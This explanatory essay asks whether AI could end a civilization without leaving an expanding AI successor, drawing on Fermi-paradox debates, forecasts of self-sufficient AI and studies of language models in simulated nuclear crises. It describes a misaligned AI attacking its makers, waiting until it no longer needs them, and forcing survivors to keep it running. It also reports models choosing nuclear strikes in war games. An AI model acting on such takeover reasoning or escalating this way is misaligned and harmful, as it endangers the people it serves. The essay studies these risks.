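# AI-triggered catastrophes that leave no surviving AI successor

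## Why a surviving AI does not explain an empty sky

Artificial intelligence could end a civilization without outlasting it, leaving neither the AI's builders nor any machine to spread through space. This possibility comes up mainly in discussions of why humanity sees no sign of anyone else in the universe. One old suggestion is that technological civilizations tend to destroy themselves, and AI is an obvious way they might do it. This could explain an empty sky if the AI perished with its makers and left nothing to see. An AI that survived would be a poor explanation, because it should itself have spread and become visible.

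### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy contains billions of stars older than the Sun, and many of them probably have planets that could support life. Michael Hart estimated in 1975 that a civilization expanding at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 650,000 years to cross the galaxy, if it lost no time to building new ships on the way. A civilization with a head start of a hundred million years could travel far more slowly and still have arrived long ago. Yet nobody has found a probe, a signal or any trace of engineering among the stars.

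In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that fills the visible universe: the right kind of star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled bodies, tool-using animals with big brains, the point humanity has now reached, and a "colonization explosion". The visible universe holds about a billion trillion stars, and as far as anyone can tell, none has reached the last step. At least one step must therefore be much less likely than it looks. Hanson called whatever makes it so rare to complete all nine steps the Great Filter. In *Where are they*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) described it as a "probability barrier", because billions of starting points have produced no visible civilization.

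The filter can be measured in powers of ten. One of Hanson's sketches has nine hard biological steps, plus the need for a suitable star and the need for the civilization not to destroy itself. If each of the eleven lets through one case in a hundred, the chance of getting past all of them is one in 10^22, which is low enough to leave a universe of 10^21 stars empty. Twelve years later, in *Beware future filters*, Hanson (2010) considered the case where only a tenth of the filter, measured in powers of ten, still lay ahead. With more than 10^20 stars in view, a tenth comes to at least two powers of ten, so humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of ever starting a visible expansion. Hanson guessed that nearly all of the filter lies in the past, perhaps at the origin of life, but was not willing to risk the future on that guess.

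So people looked for future dangers that might be big enough to explain the silence, and Bostrom's essay included AI among the candidates. More recently, *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) proposed AI as the explanation, because it may arrive before a civilization has settled a second planet.

### The visibility objection

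An AI catastrophe is a poor explanation for an empty sky because the AI could itself expand into space. The *Great Filter* entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces this point to Katja Grace. She published it in November 2010, just after finishing an undergraduate thesis on the subject at the Australian National University. The entry adds that writers, Bostrom among them, often overlook the point.

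Grace's argument starts from the definition of the Great Filter as everything that stands between dead matter and visible expansion, whether animals or machines do the expanding. Hanson had already counted machine intelligences among the likely colonists in 1998. Suppose an AI escapes its makers' control and rearranges the reachable universe to suit its goals. This would be a disaster for the makers, but their star would still have passed the entire filter. Nothing in our past light cone, the region from which light has had time to reach us, appears to have done that. If humanity is about to build such an AI, we must be roughly the first civilization in that region to get so far, and the whole filter must lie behind us.

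A little algebra shows why the killing does not help. Let N be the number of stars, p the chance that a given star produces a civilization with advanced AI, and r the pass rate, meaning the share of those civilizations that go on to produce expansion, by themselves or through their machines. An empty sky means, roughly, that

N × p × r is not much more than 1.

If a million civilizations reached advanced AI, and 999,999 of them were killed by AIs that then spread while the last one survived and spread too, the pass rate would be exactly 1. A million expansions would be visible, just as if every civilization had survived. Destructive AI of this kind cannot make r small, so the explanation for the silence has to come from p, and therefore from astronomy and biology.

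Grace also made a stronger version of the argument using the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers find themselves in our position. If the filter lies ahead, many civilizations may have reached humanity's stage, but if an expanding AI lies ahead, only about one can have, so the assumption counts against the expanding AI hypothesis. Many people reject the assumption, but the basic objection does not depend on it.

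Hanson took up Grace's point immediately. "Unfriendly AI" was then the usual term for what most people now call misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. The stock example was a machine that turns all available matter into paperclips. Hanson wrote that a powerful unfriendly AI could not be part of a future filter because "we'd see the paperclips out there". For the same reason, Hanson ruled out fast-spreading "grey goo" (runaway self-copying nanomachines) but kept the slow-spreading kind as a possibility. Another post by Hanson repeated the objection in a parenthesis about the disaster that might await humanity: "And this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible."

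Building on that parenthesis, Gregory Lewis argued in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012) that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should expect expanding AI to be what destroys civilizations, since the many civilizations the filter stopped evidently did not produce any. And if you are confident that expanding AI is the main danger, you should think that civilizations like ours hardly ever arise. Lewis added that AI might still be very dangerous. If a planet has one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life then has one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, the sky would look exactly as it does. So for anyone who shares Hanson's guess that the filter is mostly in the past, the empty sky is rather weak evidence about how safe AI is.

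The economist James D. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, calls the two risks anti-correlated because humanity can be in peril from at most one of them. In his models, convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic about long-term survival than convincing evidence for just one.

Some of Lewis's readers thought the point was too obvious to need making. One replied that people around the Singularity Institute, an early organisation working on AI risk, had always held that unfriendly AI makes the Fermi paradox worse. Another had searched for anyone who seriously argued the opposite, and found many refutations of that view but no one defending it.

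### What the objection takes for granted

Written out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. An AI destroys or displaces the civilization that built it.
2. The AI outlives its makers and spreads beyond their planet.
3. A spread of this kind is visible from far away, or would have reached Earth by now.
4. Nothing like it is visible, and nothing has reached Earth.

AIs that destroy their makers and then spread must therefore have been extremely rare, so they cannot have stopped many civilizations.

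The claim about what astronomers see is fairly secure. Hanson pointed out that ordinary, lifeless physical processes account well for the planets, stars and galaxies. Large-scale engineering would be hard to miss. Solar collectors built from a star's asteroids could catch much of its light and change its appearance, and even a small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would alter its spectrum. Hanson allowed, however, that a few small colonies in our own asteroid belt could escape notice.

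Readers of Lewis's post challenged the claim that a surviving AI would be visible more strongly. One suggested that an AI might expand at almost the speed of light. Its light would then arrive barely ahead of its machines, so any civilization still able to look at the sky would find it empty. Another reader answered that if this happened often, the early expansions would have filled most of the available space, and nearly all civilizations with empty skies would have arisen when the universe was much younger. The first reader granted that humanity's late arrival would then need explaining. The exchange did not settle much, but a fast-expanding AI does not support the theory that AI is the filter, because the filter is supposed to prevent expansion.

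The objection therefore depends on the remaining premise, that the AI survives and spreads. Most of the debate has been about whether it would spread. Hanson expected expansion on general grounds, because a few colonists are enough even if everyone else stays at home, and because competition rewards those who go. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a more modest case, arguing that once a civilization has AI and self-running industry, it becomes hard to explain why it would not send out at least quiet probes, archives or "seed" systems. Quiet probes would not be conspicuous in the sky, so this argument supports expansion better than it supports visibility. Whether a surviving AI might prefer to stay at home is a separate dispute, and it does not apply to catastrophes that destroy the AI as well.

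Survival itself got much less attention, I suspect because everyone in the original exchange had the same kind of AI in mind.

 

Lewis described an AI that far exceeds humans in every domain and replaces them as the dominant force on the planet. Hanson wrote in 2010 about a powerful AI "that would make a visible mark on the universe". The objection seems sound for AIs like these. It does not apply to an AI that helps to end a civilization while still depending on it for electricity, spare parts and repairs. Such an AI would not go on to expand, so it is consistent with an empty sky. That does not make the empty sky evidence for it, since any other sufficiently large filter would also leave the sky empty.

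Lists of dangers tend to obscure this case because they treat AI as separate from the other dangers. After ruling out powerful AI, Hanson was left with nuclear war, engineered pandemics, sudden extreme climate change, weak grey goo, growth-stopping totalitarianism and unfriendly aliens. But an AI could start a nuclear war or design a pandemic. An AI destroyed in the resulting catastrophe would also be an exception to Miller's rule that only one of the two perils can be real, because it would be both.

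*The Great Filter hypothesis* (Dougan, 2026) describes a related case in which civilizations die out through falling birth rates. Machines fill in for the missing people, then stop because they were only tools. Dougan bases this on the claim that machines will not become conscious, but consciousness seems to be the wrong requirement. Hanson remarked, in another context, that crabgrass spreads without having a purpose. To outlast their makers, the machines would need to keep themselves running and make more of themselves, which a factory might do without any inner life.

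### Three conditions and four routes

An AI catastrophe can act as a filter only if it ends the civilization that built the AI, no machine expands from that planet, and no later civilization there expands either, whether it descends from the survivors or arises from another species.

A very large number of deaths would not by itself end the civilization. A society that lost half its people but kept its factories and knowledge might reach other stars a few centuries late, a negligible delay on these time scales.

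The condition on machines covers every machine on the planet, including those that had no part in the disaster. A single automated industry able to copy itself could eventually become an expanding successor, a machine population that outlives its makers and spreads beyond their planet. This limits when the catastrophe can happen. Hanson made a similar point about ecological disaster, which would have to strike before a civilization could continue as machine intelligence.

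The Drake equation, the standard formula for estimating how many civilizations exist, uses a civilization's expected lifetime and assumes that one that disappears never recovers. Hanson noted that a social collapse like Easter Island's would have to be far more severe to end a civilization for good, so that nothing remained "to rise from the ashes and try again". Even human extinction might not do so. Hanson later asked whether other primates or mammals would evolve intelligence again, given how soon human-level intelligence followed the appearance of human-sized brains. There could be enough time for this, since Hanson's 1998 model gives the Earth an expected 0.3 billion more years of supporting life, several times the period since the dinosaurs died out.

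A catastrophe could meet all three conditions on one planet and still explain very little of why the sky looks empty. Hanson noted that even if only one world in a million escaped it, most of the filter would remain unexplained.

Four routes could in principle meet the conditions. AI could cause a war fought with nuclear, biological or other weapons of mass destruction that kills the people and ruins the industry the AI needs. A misaligned AI could attack during the period of dependence, which runs from the first AI able to help end a civilization to the first AI able to maintain and copy itself without people. That AI could then stop working once the people who kept it running are gone. Rival AI systems could fight until both they and their makers are destroyed. Or a civilization could hand its vital functions to an AI and die out when the AI halts because of a fault, a completed task or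 a corrupted goal.

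## What AI would need in order to outlive its makers

An AI can outlive its makers only if machines take over all the work that people now do to keep it running, including mining the materials for its chips, making the chips, running the power plants and repairing whatever breaks. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed the point at which AI no longer relies on people as a milestone for forecasters. Cotra wanted something more concrete than "artificial general intelligence", a term so loose that people can argue about whether it has already arrived.

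Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died. "Indefinitely" means until the machines reach hard physical limits, and Cotra expects that growing that far would involve colonizing space. An AI that meets the definition is therefore well on its way to becoming an expanding successor, and the visibility objection applies to it.

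Ability alone does not satisfy the definition. Suppose an AI could operate every robot a power station needs, but people still staff the power stations. If those people died, the AI would have to build and deploy the missing robots before the electricity ran out. Cotra allows that it might find some creative way to survive. She also doubts the gap between ability and deployment would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers could work faster and more cheaply by automating their own operations.

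### What would fail first

If everyone vanished, most of the electricity in North America would probably be off within about a day. The question-and-answer column *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* gives detailed estimates. Its writer, SDStaff Una, drew on many months spent in power-plant control rooms and asked other specialists about the plants they knew best.

| Type of plant | Likely running time with nobody there | What would probably stop it |
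|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Unanswered alarms, or no coal left in the bunkers that feed the burners |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | An event that requires a response from an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

Coal plants do badly without people because bulldozers have to push the coal onto a conveyor and an operator has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. But the grid would fail before many of the plants. Una expected scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, an unstable system within 12, and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within 24. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within a few hours even though operators were trying to prevent it.

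These guesses are old and come from one engineer. Coal supplied about half of American electricity at the time and much less now. That change probably would not keep the power on much longer, since gas plants depend on pipelines and people still have to balance the grid. National Geographic similarly estimated that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within 24 hours if their fuel stopped arriving.

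The margin can be far shorter inside a data centre. According to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026), densely packed AI hardware reaches critical temperatures within seconds if the cooling fails and no backup takes over. Schneider sells cooling equipment, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, from the engineering consultancy Cundall, also describes water temperatures rising within seconds during a power cut, while pumps switch to batteries and chillers restart on generators. Spare pumps and generators get a data centre through a single fault, but if nobody repairs the failed pump, the spare that replaces it has no backup.

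Communications would also fail early. According to *The consequences of large-scale blackouts*, landlines would fail immediately or within hours, and mobile networks would fail soon afterwards as their base stations lost power. An AI directing robots at distant mines and power stations could lose contact with them when it needed them most.

An AI with access to the control rooms could keep the power on for longer. Una also considered a slower disaster, in which operators have time to prepare. They could cut off areas that no longer needed power, split the grid into islands so that one failure did not spread, and switch off alarms that would otherwise shut a plant down. Nuclear plants might then run for a year or more before needing fuel, and hydroelectric plants until some essential part wore out. Much of that preparation is switching and scheduling, which software could do. So an AI with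 control of the grid but no robots might last for months, or possibly years, before it failed because nothing could refuel the plants or replace worn parts.

Cotra's test also requires the AIs to make copies of themselves, which is harder than staying switched on. At first they could fit smaller versions onto the computers they already had, but eventually they would need new hardware. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build buildings and power plants for the chips. The machines would have to find substitutes as easily reached materials ran out. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and perhaps with geomagnetic storms.

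To last indefinitely, an AI would have to build machines at least as fast as they wear out. If a fraction *d* of the machines wears out each year and the remaining machines can build a fraction *b*, the population changes by *b* − *d* per year. With *d* at 10 percent and *b* at 5 percent, it would halve about every 14 years. Such an AI would not be self-sufficient, but it would have decades to learn to build faster. A catastrophe most clearly leaves no successor when the power fails before the machines can build much.

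### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thought this was far too soon. Clara Collier interviewed them both for the magazine *Asterisk* in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI in the next 20 years below 10 percent. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

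They disagree less about intelligence than these numbers suggest. According to Cotra, Lee said that AI could plausibly gain the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but would then lack enough bodies to do the work. Lee is pessimistic because of how long machines have taken to move from prototype to everyday use. Six years before the interview, Lee visited a university campus where small wheeled robots delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed likely to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, possibly because of maintenance costs and thin profits. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, now has working technology but will still need years to expand. Lee allowed 10 to 20 years for humanoid robots to go from a fully capable prototype to the 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines that might replace human workers.

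Lee did not think a fully capable robot prototype existed yet. The human hand has many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Durability worried Lee even more. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut.

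Cotra thought the robots' brains were probably a bigger problem than their bodies, as with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make much more use of the bodies that factories already produce. Collier mentioned the reply that robots could make up for poor touch with other sensors, as some self-driving cars use lidar and radar to detect what cameras miss. Lee conceded that reliable, cheap robots with bad hands could still do most jobs, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs.

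Lee thought that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Much of what the workers know has never been written down, such as the settings a particular machine needs or the faults it develops. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error. The second answer seems weaker after a sudden catastrophe, when an AI would have to learn while its existing chips and power plants were wearing out.

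Lee also questioned how profitable automation would be. Replacing a chip plant's staff would save their salaries, but it would not necessarily make the plant run much faster, and most of the routine work there is probably automated already. Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more plants, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the dominant manufacturer, can supply, and trained staff are scarce outside Taiwan. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable but suspected that tacit knowledge made them hard to build.

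Even if chip plants are profitable to automate, an AI also depends on thousands of obscure suppliers that might not be. When Collier raised this, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would learn such jobs together, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history at about the same time. I find this the least certain step in the ten-year forecast, because self-sufficiency requires the unprofitable jobs too, and a missing lubricant could matter as much as a missing lithography machine.

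Cotra also thinks AI may be able to do without most of this industry. Very capable AIs in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research that produced tiny, self-copying, partly biological machines. These could grow from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, without quartz mines or chip plants. Lee did not rule this out, but thought it might need a new kind of technology that took decades to develop. There is very little evidence either way. If it worked, AI could become self-sufficient when there were hardly any humanoid robots, so counting robots cannot firmly establish the earliest date this could happen.

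### How many robots there are

On the robot route, both said the number of humanoids was worth watching, and Lee said a rapid rise, even in mediocre ones, would be a sign that Lee had been wrong. The number is rising rapidly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year and projected over 50,000 for the full year, about three times the 2025 total. The 2026 count had passed 38,000 by early December, according to a Chinese news report, Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

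Most of these robots do nothing that would keep an AI running. In the first half of the year, more than 60 percent of shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places.

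Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, examined what would happen if humanoid robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. Output had been doubling every six months, but they did not trust the trend because it started from a tiny base and buyers mostly wanted the robots for research or publicity. The tightest limit on parts was the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Existing reducer factories could support about 500,000 humanoids a year. A new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they thought the world could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Their estimates leave out robots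 building robots, which would speed up production later.

Other forecasts are lower. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030. Another firm, Omdia, forecasts that shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s (reported in Fortune, 2026).

Suppose humanoid production doubles every year from 50,000 in 2026, reaching 800,000 in 2030, which is between these two forecasts. Factories would then have built about 100 million humanoids by the end of 2036, the low end of Lee's range. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not by roughly that year, so the number of robots alone does not rule out the ten-year forecast, but poor durability could. Factories would be making about 50 million robots a year by then, and if each lasted only a week, only about a million would be working at any time.

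Ordinary factory robots are far more numerous, but their number is growing much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* put the number at 5 million in 2025, up 9 percent from the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. This fits Lee's picture of the near future, in which a cheap machine bolted to the floor does 95 to 99 percent of a job and a person does the rest. Such an economy could be extremely productive and still stop if the people disappeared.

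Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, later put this in terms of what would happen to an industry's output if people left. In every major industry so far, output would fall by 100 percent. An industry reaches what Cotra calls "adequacy" when output would first fall by less than that, "parity" when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. For the production of AI itself, including chips and power plants, adequacy comes close to self-sufficiency, although the machines would also have to build replacements faster than they wore out. Probably nobody would notice when adequacy arrived, because no company would hand an industry over to machines that could only just run it.

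### Weaker and stronger thresholds

Some people might survive a catastrophe, and an AI that could not sustain itself alone might be able to with their help. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population sustained by a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, with the AI telling them what to do. Lee thought an arrangement like this would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Somebody would have to be on site wherever the AI needed work done, whether at a mine in Chile or at forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra had in mind millions of robots with only a few thousand people filling the gaps, but Lee did not think a few thousand would be enough.

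Cotra guessed that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. Neither had a detailed count, and Cotra said somebody ought to make one.

Whether a collapse, in which industrial civilization falls but some people survive, would leave an AI successor depends heavily on how many people the AI needs to keep it running. If it needs tens of millions of workers spread across many countries, almost any collapse would end it. If it needs only a few thousand, it might survive nearly anything short of human extinction, provided that its equipment was intact and it could persuade or force enough of the right people to help. It might later replace them with robots and become self-sufficient.

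A self-sufficient AI might still be unable to leave its planet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a June 2026 paper, sets a higher threshold, at which a civilization can maintain and extend its industry away from home with little help from living beings. Such a civilization would need AI that could manage long projects unsupervised and robots that could build and repair in unfamiliar places. It would also have to process local ice and metals, make at least some critical parts away from home, keep computers running for centuries, and launch probes to nearby stars. The paper estimates, only as a rule of thumb, that this threshold is roughly 50 to 200 years away.

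The paper argues that some civilizations past this threshold would send probes because a probe takes little energy to launch and provides a backup that would survive the loss of their home. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for an industry of that size even after allowing for losses. Some civilizations would decline, but there would be no probes only if all of them did, and there is no reason to expect independent civilizations to have the same values. The argument is fairly persuasive, provided that at least some of these civilizations, or their machines, care about preserving something.

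If Cotra is right about self-sufficiency and the paper is right about space industry, AI could spend decades or longer able to survive without people but unable to leave Earth. A disaster during that period could still destroy it. If Lee's median is right, the period might be short or might not exist.

### The period of dependence

The longer the period when AI is dangerous but not yet self-sufficient, the greater the chance of a catastrophe that leaves no AI successor.

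Let *h* be the yearly hazard, meaning the chance per year that AI brings about the end of a civilization that has survived so far, and let the period last *T* years. The chance of surviving a short interval d*t* is 1 − *h* d*t*. Multiplying these chances together over the whole period gives exp(−*hT*), so the chance of losing the civilization at some point during it is

1 − exp(−*hT*).

Nobody has measured the annual hazard, and I use 1 percent only because it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. At that rate, the chance of losing the civilization is 9.5 percent over a period of 10 years and 39 percent over 50 years. If the period began now, 10 years would roughly match Cotra's forecast and 50 years would roughly match Lee's median. With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chances would be about 1 percent and 5 percent. A Great Filter would have to eliminate far more than 39 percent of civilizations.

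The hazard would change from year to year, so *hT* would become the sum of the yearly hazards. It might rise as AI grew more capable, or fall as governments learned to control it. Lee gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that self-sufficiency never comes. In that case the period would have no end, and any constant hazard, however small, would eventually destroy the civilization unless its people first spread to other worlds.

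*T* could also be zero, with no chance of a catastrophe in the period, if the first AI able to help end a civilization could already live without people. This might happen if a society automated its mines and factories long before its AI became dangerous. Cotra expects an order closer to the opposite on Earth, with AI taking over AI research first and the physical work of producing chips and power later. An AI that could do advanced research could probably also help design weapons, so *T* is unlikely to be zero here. The period may already have begun, if existing models could give serious help to somebody trying to start a nuclear war or a pandemic.

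A misaligned AI that planned ahead would have a reason to wait until the period of dependence was over, but a war or an accident could come at any time. Cotra's test doesn't account for war damage, because in it a plague kills the people and leaves every factory and power line standing. An AI that could carry on after a plague might not survive the bombing of its power stations and chip plants. A war could therefore leave no AI successor even well after the period of dependence had ended.

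## War and weapons of mass destruction brought about by AI

People could destroy their civilization with the help of an AI that always did as it was told. A president might act on a false warning from a machine, or a terrorist might get a chatbot's help with a virus. The AI would not need goals of its own or the ability to survive without people, so such a catastrophe could come early, while AI still depended on human workers. Whether the AI was destroyed too would depend on the weapon.

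### How AI could help to start a nuclear war

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because the system was new and showed only a handful of missiles. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, writes that arms-control scholars have for four decades taken this incident to show that states should keep people in charge and protect the time between the alert and the decision. The center adds that all nine nuclear-armed states are now building and deploying systems that shorten that time.

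AI could also make warnings more accurate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute lists better strategic warning among the benefits in SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), alongside a greater risk of inadvertent escalation. Whether the danger rises or falls overall depends on how people treat the warnings that are still wrong. Suppose serious false alarms occur *f* times a year, and each has a chance *q* of leading to a launch. When both numbers are small, the yearly hazard from false alarms is roughly

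*f* × *q*.

If there were one serious false alarm per decade, and each had a 1 percent chance of causing a launch, the risk of a launch from a false alarm would be 0.1 percent a year. If AI halved the number of false alarms but tripled the chance that leaders acted on one, the risk would rise to 0.15 percent. These numbers are invented, but having fewer false alarms probably would make leaders more likely to act on one. An officer whose warning system had been right for thirty years would have much less reason to doubt an alarm than Petrov, whose system was new.

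In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls this tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment automation bias, and thinks leaders under stress are especially prone to it. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, also worries about bad advice. Commanders might have to choose quickly from a list of responses that an algorithm drew up without the more imaginative diplomatic options, so a leader could make the final decision and still have little real choice.

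Speed makes both problems worse. If one side can find targets and plan strikes in minutes, the other has a reason to speed up too. According to *When the world's at stake*, an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, machines could work faster than people can supervise them, and errors could spread unnoticed through connected systems even if people still made the decisions.

AI might also threaten the weapons a country relies on for retaliation. Nuclear-armed states deter attack by being able to hit back after a first strike, so they hide some of their missiles in submarines or move them around on trucks. An AI that was good at combining satellite pictures, sonar and other data might find these missiles. A government that expected to lose its missiles this way would be tempted to fire them early in a crisis, even if the AI could not actually find them.

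A conventional war could have a similar effect. Kimball points out that autonomous weapons with AI-assisted targeting could strike sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. Kimball cites India's 2025 war with Pakistan as a precedent for attacks on such sites. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the precedent is also somewhat reassuring.

None of these routes involves a machine that launches missiles on its own, though public discussion tends to begin there, as *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes. The paper, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global policy, argues that military technology works through training, doctrine and routine, and that armed forces absorb new technology slowly. If so, a sudden improvement in AI might take years to reach a missile base.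 But other protections have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 and nothing has replaced it.

AI might also have a steadying effect in some circumstances. John Shanahan, a retired American general quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wrote in 2025 that many experts who worry about AI recognize this. But he expected the risks of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in a launch, to outweigh the benefits.

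### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers cannot observe an AI advising a president in a real nuclear crisis, so they have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in simulated ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which eight imaginary countries, all run by copies of the same model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (one peaceful, one starting with an invasion and one starting with a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

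All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. Nuclear attacks were rare. They made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without safety training was far more violent, and nuclear attacks made up about 7 percent of its actions. It gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for one attack.

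Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a longer and more demanding game. Two models led rival nuclear superpowers, and on each turn both had to assess the situation, predict the other's move, announce an intention and choose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither side knew what the other was about to do. Each model had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

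In all 21 games, which totaled 329 turns, at least one side made nuclear threats or displays. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position. Nuclear threats were not very effective, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

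GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one it was cautious, and it lost every time it played against another model. In games with a deadline it won three quarters of the time and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, and in two of these games Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain some of the change.

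*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision, whether to launch a nuclear strike. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a game against a country with none. Launching guaranteed victory, nobody could retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refuse to answer a direct question about using nuclear weapons.

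Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition. The other four models' launch rates depended more on the conditions. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and varied only the language in which the model had to reason. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese, it often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike without being prompted.

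The largest of these experiments had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Half of its 151 scenarios described a crisis in which a real nuclear-armed state had to choose between no escalation, conventional threats, conventional force, nuclear threats and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

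The answers were unstable, however. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent of the crisis questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and the right advice may differ.

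### What the simulations leave out

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, and it looks like a different model in each.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it reached or chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a superpower through a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed end | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |
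| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real state | Under 2% of answers |

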